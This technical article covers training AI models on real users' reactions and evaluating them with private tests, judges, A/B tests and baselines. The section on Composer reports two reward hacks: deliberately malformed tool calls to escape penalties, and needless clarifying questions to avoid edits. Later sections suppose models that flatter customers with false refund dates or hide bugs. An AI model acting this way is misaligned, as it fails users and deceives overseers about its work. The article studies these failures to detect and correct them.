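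4. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
6. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the next round begins.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

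The reason for the hurry lies in the method of updating the weights. Tab's training uses a policy gradient, which estimates how to change the weights $\theta$ to raise the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model did and $R$ is the reward. The average must be taken over actions of the current model, $\pi_\theta$, but after a single update the recorded actions come from the previous model. Data a few hours old are still a good approximation, but last month's may not be. For example, if the model has since started adding a comment to every function, the old data contain no reactions to those comments. Jackson and colleagues add that stale data make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping.

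The signal is also noisy. People dismiss good suggestions because they are in the middle of a thought, and accept poor ones they plan to fix later. Even without such mistakes, a yes or no carries little information. Measuring an acceptance rate of about 25% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 190,000 suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but a support team with 500 conversations a day would need more than a year to reach the same precision. A team of that size will usually learn more by asking its experts to compare replies.

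### A reward for code completions

Tab can make a suggestion every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and wrong suggestions are distracting. Sometimes the programmer's next action is impossible to predict, and it is better to show nothing. Cursor therefore needed a reward that also taught the model when not to make a suggestion.

In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

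$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 60% chance of being accepted earns 0.35 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Since showing nothing earns 0, the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A company could raise this threshold to 40% by setting the reward to 0.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection.

Simpler rewards would work badly. If rejections carried no penalty, the model would gain by always making a suggestion. If the reward were the acceptance rate itself, the model could score well by suggesting only closing brackets and other text that users were almost certain to accept. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the option of jumping to another place in the code.

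GitHub Copilot used to have a separate filter that decided whether to show a suggestion. According to a 2022 analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, a small statistical model scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the completion model itself, because it already represents the code in far more detail than 11 features can.

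The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept about 253 and reject 537 instead of 750. The training therefore seems to have removed unwanted suggestions without adding many useful ones. That was the purpose of the reward, but it is a smaller improvement than making the model 28% better.

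### Composer's two reward hacks

Users' reactions to Composer are harder to score, because a user may keep an edit, change it or write an annoyed message. Cursor ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one. The new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which could explain part of the drop in complaints. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these modest gains.

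The training also produced two reward hacks. In one, Composer exploited the way Cursor handled invalid tool calls. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and a call in the wrong format fails. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, an attempt with valid calls earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty because the example is left out. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

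In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This was harder to spot because a good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A quirk of the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, although they don't describe the new formula.

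In both cases, Composer learned to score zero where an attempt would probably have scored less. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because the programmer hasn't asked for anything. Composer's users have asked for something, so avoiding the task is a failure. A support team would face the same problem if its model could hand difficult customers to a human without lowering its score.

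### Learning from the code that users keep

A rejection doesn't show what code the programmer wanted instead, but programmers usually go on to write that code themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this code to train a completion model at the Chinese company Tencent. They used SFT rather than reinforcement learning, but their data came from the same sort of everyday use.

When a programmer's editor requests a completion, the system records the code just before and after the cursor, then tracks changes in the gap between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is in the gap as the correct completion. This may be much longer than a single suggestion should be, so another language model cuts it down to the next line or function call. Further checks remove code with errors, passwords left in the text, and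 cases where it is unclear whether the model should have suggested anything.

Some of the right answers are empty because the programmer was deleting code or just moving around. With 50,000 examples, the researchers found that one empty example for every ten others worked best. When there were too many empty examples, the model tended not to suggest anything.

They trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on those 50,000 examples. Among programmers at Tencent Cloud, the acceptance rate rose over five months from 25.7%, with a model trained with SFT on conventional data, to 35.7%, while the team kept improving how it prepared the data. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 25.01% with the conventional model and 37.55% with the Echo model, which is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's own programmers. In a separate test on Python, results improved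 as the researchers went from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, though not at every step.

Judging by Tab, a model can game its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, though Dong and colleagues say it can't. They also report the share of all code that the model wrote, which rose only from 35.2% to 38.3% inside Tencent. If the model had made as many suggestions as before, of the same length, the jump in acceptance should have raised that share to 43% or more. The Echo model therefore probably made fewer or shorter suggestions. It still wrote more of the code that programmers kept, so the improvement is real but smaller than the ten-point rise in acceptance suggests.

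A programmer's final code isn't always good code, either. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a temporary "compromise", such as a workaround before a deadline. Their checks catch invalid syntax and inconsistent variables, but a workaround usually passes both, and a model that learns from thousands of workarounds will suggest more of them.

### What counts as a resolved conversation

In customer service, the most important user reaction is often silence. Intercom's AI agent, Fin, answers questions from the customers of other businesses, which pay $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. (The company has since renamed itself Fin, as Roche (2026) notes in *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates*.) Under Fin's pricing rules, a resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It is assumed if the customer leaves after an answer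 without asking for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough. Fergal Reid, who leads Intercom's AI work, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that confirmed resolutions are about 30–40% as common as assumed ones.

Some of the rules exclude false successes. Replying to a greeting doesn't count as a resolution. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never answers, the business pays nothing. If the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. But if a customer leaves out of frustration, the conversation still counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human.

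Even a user's reply can be misread. Intercom uses a model to sort replies into positive feedback, negative feedback and neither. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) compared two such models with a stronger one, Claude 4 Sonnet, on 5,000 replies. Claude gave a different label to about one in seven of the replies they had labelled positive and nearly a quarter of those they had labelled negative. In one conversation, Fin said that only a human could unlock the customer's card, offered to find one and asked whether that was what the customer was looking for. The customer accepted with "Yes please", which the larger of the two models classified as positive feedback on the answer.

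A stranger problem is that users' reactions can depend on how long an answer takes. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes an experiment from late 2024 in which Intercom delayed Fin's answers by 5 to 20 seconds in a random 10% of conversations and changed nothing else. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase came from assumed resolutions, as expected, because some people don't wait for an answer. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points with the longer delays, and satisfaction scores showed no clear change. Two follow-up experiments had similar results. Tabacof's best explanation is that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken some effort.

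The delay can't have improved the answers, so even a customer's thanks partly depend on something other than the help received. Reid notes that this can distort training and testing, because longer answers take longer to write and may get more resolutions for that reason alone. Intercom still went on to make Fin faster, reasoning that nobody likes slow software.

### Intercom's Apex models

Intercom's training loop is slower than Cursor's. In early 2026, shortly before Intercom released its first Apex model, Reid said that the company's reinforcement learning used a model trained to predict whether a real customer would consider an issue resolved, rather than live conversations. Intercom trained the policy against these predictions, checks on length and formatting, and the verdicts of AI judges, then tested the finished version on real customers before release. Reid considered this fast enough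 because customers' questions change over months rather than days. The method resembles classic RLHF, but its reward model is trained on customers' behaviour instead of labellers' comparisons, so over-optimisation is a risk here too.

Apex 1.0 is based on an open-weight model with hundreds of billions of parameters, which Intercom has declined to name. By late March 2026, it was writing the answers in nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations. According to Intercom figures reported by VentureBeat, Apex resolved 73.1% of conversations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex also hallucinated 65% less often than Sonnet 4.6 and cost about a fifth as much to run as the general models.

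A two-point lead is no larger than the effect of the delays in Tabacof's experiment. But Apex was 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, so any effect of speed probably worked against Apex. The drop in hallucinations also makes it less likely that Apex was just better at getting people to leave. Intercom reports in *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. This is a single case that Intercom chose to publicise, and Apex had replaced Sonnet 4.0, which is older than the models in the main comparison.

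According to Fin's product page, Apex 2.0 produced 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. The gain in confirmed resolutions is more convincing than a rise in the number of customers who don't reply would be. However, Intercom changed the base model and added new training data at the same time, so the figures don't show how much the new data contributed. Apex for Procedures, a related model for requests with several steps, had 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model Intercom tested for that work.

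Fin's average resolution rate across all clients is a poor measure of the training. It was 67% when Apex 1.0 came out, and Intercom later put it at 76%. But Reid attributed most of Fin's earlier progress, from about 30% to nearly 70%, to better systems for finding and ranking help articles, not to the model that writes the answers. The rate also depends on what people ask. Anthropic, which uses Fin for customer support, reported 50.8% in its first month.

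### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users, because a model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores their reactions. But they argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, while real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each hack helps the company find and fix a problem in its training.

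The argument holds for failures that users notice quickly. A programmer will notice a command that fails to run or a fourth unnecessary question, and a company that monitors complaints will learn of the problem within days. A fixed grader might never penalize either one.

Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. Users were reacting to Composer throughout, but training still made it ask more needless questions because the reward didn't properly count users' annoyance. Staff found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code. The claim that a higher reward means a better model also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which a reward hack gives reason to doubt.

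Composer's users typically react within an hour, and they can't object to problems they haven't noticed by then. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to fix a crash, and the agent might write code that hides the error instead of removing its cause. The program runs, so the programmer keeps the edit, and Cursor's measure counts it as a success. If someone discovers weeks later that the program has been losing data, the model has already been rewarded for the edit.

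Customer service has the same problem. The travel company's refunds take up to ten days. If its model tells a guest five days, the guest is likely to be happier, say thanks and leave, which counts as a confirmed resolution. If the guest then phones on day six to ask where the money is, the resolution still counts, because Intercom's rules would cancel it only if the guest returned to the original conversation. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the error is systematic. As long as guests thank the model more often for "five days" than for "ten days", training on their reactions favours the wrong answer. Training on approval can teach a model to flatter and deceive in much the same way.

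Reid said that Intercom checks whether confirmed resolutions keep pace with assumed ones, to avoid building a "deflection machine" that merely gets rid of customers. This check would catch a model that makes customers leave without replying, but not one that satisfies them with a wrong refund date.

### Measures that take longer

Telling a useful answer from a convenient one usually means waiting to see what happens next. A company could set a later check against each of the quick signals:

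| Quick signal | What it can hide | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer accepts a suggestion | They rewrite it a few minutes later | How much of the suggestion is still there after a month |
| An agent's edit stays in the code | Nobody has looked at it again | Later bug fixes, reversals and security problems in the same lines |
| A customer stops writing | They gave up or phoned instead | New contact about the same booking within 30 days, by any channel |
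| A customer says thanks | The answer was pleasant but wrong | Whether the refund arrived when the reply said it would |

None of these checks is perfect. Code can survive for a month because nobody uses it, and a customer who has given up on the company won't phone again. So it helps to have experienced agents review a random sample of conversations, including those in which the customer went silent. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 conversations with the old model are counted as resolved, and reviewers find that 90% of those customers got the right help. With the new model, 730 are counted as resolved, but only 85% of those customers got the right help. The resolution rate has risen by three percentage points, while the number of customers helped has fallen from 630 to about 620.

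Reviewers shouldn't have a stake in the result. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* warns of a conflict of interest when a vendor charges for resolved conversations and its own AI decides which ones were resolved. It recommends a separate quality score and offers Fin's own as an example. An Intercom client would have better reason to trust a sample that the client's own staff had checked.

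A trial at the Chinese shopping site Taobao shows why speed and quality need separate measures. For 17 days in August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an AI agent on suitable chats. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* reports that the AI agent made service faster, but customers were no happier with the chats it handled. When a human took over because a customer was already frustrated, the result was usually still bad. Taobao's agent predates current models, and the trial didn't involve training on users' reactions. But a reward based on how quickly conversations ended would have scored those faster chats as an improvement.

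Later checks arrive too slowly for a loop that runs every five hours, and they are hard to trace to a particular output. Dong and colleagues note that when a task lasts days or weeks, it is difficult to tell which of the model's suggestions led to the final code. A company can still train on quick reactions and use the slower measures to decide whether to change the reward. If the versions with the highest rewards also lead to more repeat calls a month later, the company is rewarding the wrong behavior. Longer tasks may narrow the gap between quick reactions and later checks. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result, which will make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit.

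## Testing a model trained for one task

A company sees users' reactions only after it releases a model. To decide whether to release it, the company needs a held-out test set, a collection of examples kept out of training and used only to measure performance. Few examples in public benchmarks resemble the travel company's messages, so its support team has to build a test from its own work.

### Building a private test

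A random sample of messages shows how often each kind arrives, but not how much harm a wrong reply does. Suppose the team's messages fall into three groups:

| Type of message | Share of messages | Cost of a wrong reply | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a refund will arrive | 70% | $5 | 10% | 5% |
| Changing a booking | 28% | $30 | 20% | 15% |
| Guest stranded or unsafe | 2% | $1,000 | 10% | 20% |

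In 1,000 messages, the new model makes 81 mistakes costing about $5,400 in total, while the old one makes 128 costing about $4,000. A random sample of 400 messages probably wouldn't reveal that the new model's mistakes cost more, because it would contain about eight messages from stranded guests, and the two models would differ by less than one mistake on them. The team could instead take 150 messages of each common type and 100 of the rare type, then weight each type's error rate by its frequency or by the cost of its mistakes.

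The source of the questions can also affect which system scores better. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers to those of three general models. An earlier study, which used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account, had found that general tools did better. The studies also differed in their graders and scoring, so the questions may not fully explain the different results. But people probably ask each tool the kinds of questions it answers well, so a company should be wary of any test that uses questions from a vendor's own users.

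Two experts should label each item independently, without seeing the model's answer, because a fluent answer can sway them. The team can then use kappa to measure how well the experts agree, and have a senior colleague settle the differences. If 5% of the labels are still wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

The test items also have to be truly separate from the training data. A guest whose flight was cancelled may write three times about the same booking. If the team splits messages at random, two may end up in training and the third in the test, where the model can repeat an outcome it has already seen. The team should therefore keep all of a customer's messages on the same side of the split. A hospital should split by patient, because doctors copy text from one note to the next, and an investment firm should keep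 all versions of a document together. Splitting by date, for example training on messages up to June and testing on July and August, also shows how the model handles new policies and new problems. Two customers may still paste in the same airline notice, so it is also worth searching for near-copies.

The team needs a third set as well, usually called a development set, for choosing between versions of the model.

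### How many items the test needs

Suppose the old model gets 78% of its test items right and the new one gets 85%. If each answered a separate set of $n$ items, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22 + 0.85 \times 0.15}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference. With 200 items each, the margin is 7.6 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from −0.6 to 14.6 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items, so with 800 each the margin is 3.8 points and the range is 3.2 to 10.8 points.

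Giving both models the same items is cheaper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each item and calculating the standard error from those differences. The results on 200 shared items might look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 148 | 8 | 156 |
| Old model wrong | 22 | 22 | 44 |
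| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The models differ on 30 items, or 15%, and the standard error is now

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.07^2}{200}} \approx 0.027$$

The interval is 5.3 points either way, so the true gain is probably between 1.7 and 12.3 points. Pairing narrows the interval because both models get many of the same messages right or wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the models would differ on about 61 messages and pairing would not help, but a trained model usually fails on many of the same messages as the model it came from.

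The same reasoning tells a team how many items to collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \mathrm{Var}(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is a model's score on an item. If the models differ on 15% of items, detecting a gain of 7 points takes about 230 items, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 1,300. Many of the small gains that companies report would need tests of that size.

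These formulas assume that the items are independent. If 40 of the 200 messages come from guests stranded by the same storm, they provide much less information than 40 unrelated messages. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. Wrongly assuming independence seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical testing software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

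A model may also give different answers to the same message. Averaging several answers to each message reduces this noise, but it can't replace having more messages. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question cut the variance in half, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour the team wants to measure.

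Comparing many versions also makes false differences more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce an average of 0.75 false differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the items.

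### Blind comparison by experts

To test full replies, experts have to compare what the models write. They should see two replies to the same message, in identical formatting and random order, without knowing which model wrote which.

Feng and colleagues tested four systems: OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For each question, the software picked two of the systems at random, and a physician in the relevant specialty compared their answers on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Physicians could also rate the answers as equal. In all, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21.

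Blinding doesn't remove every bias. Physicians tended to rate the longer of two answers as more accurate and more complete, whichever system wrote it. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which probably explains part of its low score. Experts may also recognise the style of a product they already use. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. The team can check for both effects by reporting results separately for longer and shorter answers, and for experts who do and don't already use the product.

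OpenEvidence also ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed it. The researchers, who were independent of the company, set the analysis plan in advance and published the questions and ratings.

### Model judges

Many teams use a language model as the judge instead. Its known biases are toward longer answers, answers in a particular position (often the first) and answers in its own style. A team can control for position by judging every pair in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts agree. Length is harder to control for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The simplest precaution against a judge's bias toward its own style is to use a judge from a different developer than the models under test. The model used as the grader shouldn't also be the judge, for the same reason as in rubric training.

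Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians, without extra training or a rubric. The judges generally picked the same winner, OpenEvidence, but ranked the other systems differently. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

| Judge | Average agreement with physicians' rankings |
|---|---|
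| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |
| All three combined | −0.07 |

GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, where physicians ranked them last. The figures are rough because, with only four systems, swapping two adjacent systems in a ranking changes tau by a third. The result still matters to a company checking whether its new model is slightly better than the old one, because the judges were least reliable when the systems did not clearly differ in quality. The judges also reported wider gaps between systems than the physicians did.

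Other studies are more encouraging, partly because the judge has a narrower question to answer. In *PRBench* (2025), judges checked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each item of an expert rubric. Two of the three judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60, against 0.59 between experts). *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured work, such as extracting facts from records, and 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's marks for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam diverged substantially from those of the human examiners.

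Stronger judges agree more closely with human experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), which used 72 research ideas, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with those of human experts, whose scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. The correlation for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was 0.43. But matching the agreement between experts is a low standard, as it was for the psychotherapy judge, and it doesn't rule out a consistent bias towards one system. Scoring hundreds of items cancels out most random disagreement but not such a bias.

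### Calibrating a judge

A team can measure a judge's errors by having experts label some of the same replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses two numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad replies that it rejects. If the judge passes a share $p$ of a model's replies, the true share of good ones is approximately

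$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose experts label 200 replies from several models and find 120 good and 80 bad. The judge passes 108 of the good ones, so $q_1 = 0.90$, and rejects 56 of the bad ones, so $q_0 = 0.70$. It then passes 60% of the old model's replies and 66% of the new one's. Correcting for its errors gives 50% and 60%, so the judge overrated both models and understated the gap between them.

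This assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both models, which is doubtful after training. The new model's bad replies may sound more confident, and the judge may reject only 60% of them. In that case, the new model's corrected score would be 52%, and nearly all of the gain would disappear. The expert-labelled sample should therefore include enough replies from each model to estimate the judge's errors on each one separately.

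Even if the judge scores 1,000 replies from the old model, the corrected 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, mainly because the estimate of $q_0$ is based on 80 bad replies. If the experts had labelled 200 random replies from the old model and the team had ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points. A mediocre judge with a small calibration set can therefore be worse than no judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrections become unstable when the calibration set is small, and that the set must be representative. A judge is more useful when it is accurate, or when the team can use one large calibration set to test many similar versions.

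### Choosing the best version

A training project produces many versions of a model, with different settings, data and stopping points. If the team tests them all on the same items and keeps the best, the winning score will be too high, even though no version trained on those items.

Suppose 16 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tests them on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 16 will be about 1.8 standard errors above the average, so the top-scoring version will appear to be about 85% accurate, even though it is no better than the others. Versions of the same model tend to share mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

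In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much a score overstates accuracy when the same items are used to select a version and to score it. They studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and a rewrite was kept if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. The model's weights did not change. With 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When one model started from instructions that were already good, its scores on the 16 items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.

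The problem gets worse when each result influences what the team tries next, because information about the test leaks into the model through the team's decisions. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with labels chosen by coin flip. A contestant who sees only scores, not the questions or answers, submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. With 200 labels and 100 submissions, the vote would score about 65% on those labels and 50% on any others.

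*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to use a test set many times. The team gets test results only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each version's training score with its test score. If the scores are close, the algorithm reports only that. Otherwise, it gives the test score with a little random noise added. Most answers therefore reveal almost nothing about the test items, and the method has a mathematical guarantee as long as the scores don't differ too often. In a simulation with random labels, ordinary reuse of a test set produced an apparent accuracy of 63%, while Thresholdout kept the reported figure close to the true 50%.

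Language models trained on a few thousand examples often score far higher on those examples than on new ones, and this gap would quickly use up the allowance. A team could instead compare the test set with its development set, since the guarantee doesn't require a comparison with the training data. The simulation also used 10,000 test items. With only 200, the noise needed to protect the test set would hide most real improvements.

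Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It reveals a new score only if it beats the best so far by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. In the form that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. With the 200 shared messages above, this would be about 2.7 points, so if the previous best was 80% and a new version of the model scored 82%, the Ladder would still report 80%. This hides small gains due to luck, and each new best score makes the next one harder to reach.

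Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating competition, and the rankings hardly changed because the contestants had overfitted very little. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the previous best are already following something like the Ladder.

For most companies, a second, untouched test is more practical than either algorithm. The team compares versions on the development set, picks one, and runs it once on the final test. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A support team receives new messages every day, so it can label a fresh final test for each major release. Hardt (2015) warned in *The reusable holdout* that a company's internal benchmark can become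 unreliable through repeated use for choosing models and settings.

Reusing test data has one small benefit when a company compares an update with the model it already runs. The company chose its current model partly because of a lucky score, so that score is probably too high, and an update has to beat it. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) shows that this makes the company less likely to adopt an update that is no better, but it can also make the company reject a real improvement.

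### A/B tests on live work

An A/B test, such as Cursor's test of Composer 1.5, measures what happens when people use a model's replies, whereas a private test measures the replies themselves. Meta ran an A/B test of a model that suggests variations on advertisers' text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Meta had trained with SFT on curated ads. They then trained a reward model on pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, treating the ad that more people clicked on as preferred, and used PPO to train the ad-writing model against the reward model. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 US advertisers received either the new model or the SFT version.

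Advertisers with the new model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 13%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain even with this many advertisers. These advertisers also created 18.5% more ad variations. Meta used clicks both as the reward in training and as the outcome in the test. It would have preferred to measure purchases, but they were too rare to give a clear signal.

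The researchers randomised by advertiser because ads by the same advertiser aren't independent. For the same reason, the travel company should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a model, so that a customer who writes twice gets the same model both times. If agents edit the drafts, the company may have to assign agents instead, because an agent who sees good drafts from one model may start to write differently when using the other.

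The company should choose the outcome, the length of the test and the smallest worthwhile gain before it starts. If it checks the results daily and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, it will often mistake a chance difference for a real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resolved conversations from 70% to 73%, it needs about 3,550 independent conversations in each group. At 500 conversations a day across both groups, that takes about two weeks. Detecting a fall in serious errors from 0.5% to 0.4% would take about 70,000 in each group, or more than nine months. Live tests are therefore a poor way to find rare, serious errors, and a private test with extra cases likely to cause them is faster and safer.

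### Regression tests

Training a model on refund messages may damage behavior the team never meant to change, such as replying in Spanish or refusing to reveal another guest's address. Regression tests check for such damage on fixed sets of examples. The team decides how large a loss it will accept, then runs the tests on every candidate model.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that the new model is as good as the old one. Suppose that on a 100-item test, each model gets five items right that the other gets wrong. The measured difference is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 6 points either way, so the test can't rule out a 5-point loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which require the whole interval to lie within limits fixed in advance. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged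 model to check that the method doesn't report a change when there is none. Some requirements, such as never revealing an address, need a review of every failure instead of an average.

### What to compare the trained model with

A gain depends on the starting point, and four comparisons answer different questions:

| Compare the trained model with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The untuned model with the same prompt | Whether training improved the results |
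| The same untuned model with a carefully developed prompt | Whether the team needed training to get them |
| The same model after SFT alone | Whether preference training or reinforcement learning added anything |
| A current general model, also well prompted | Whether the project produced the best available option |

Weak baselines have misled researchers before. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untuned models than other tests had. One paper gave a Qwen maths model 49% on a set of 500 problems, while others put it at about 64%. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the untuned model had done elsewhere with better settings. A commenter objected that better settings might have raised the trained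 models' scores too, but nobody could check because those models had not been released. The criticism therefore shows only that the gains were unproven.

Part of a model's gain may also come from learning the test's format. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave untuned and fine-tuned models the same brief training on a test's format and type of question. On reasoning tasks, most of the difference between their scores disappeared. A company may be happy with a model that has only learned the right format, but a few examples in the prompt might achieve the same result for less money.

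The SFT comparison is easy to omit, as Bridgewater did, or to get wrong. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a project to reduce false statements, one SFT run sometimes produced gibberish because its learning rate was too high. With a lower rate, SFT beat the untuned model by 8 percentage points in one setting but remained more than 15 points behind reinforcement learning. The researchers ran that baseline only once. Stopping at the first learning rate would have exaggerated the advantage of reinforcement learning. Each baseline should get about as much effort as the trained model, including a similar number of attempts on the development set.

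Even good studies omit some of these comparisons. Meta's A/B test measured what reinforcement learning added to SFT, but didn't test whether a newer general model would have written better ads. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little medical prompting, so they showed that OpenEvidence outperformed those models as a doctor would ordinarily find them, but didn't test it against the same models set up as well as a hospital could manage.

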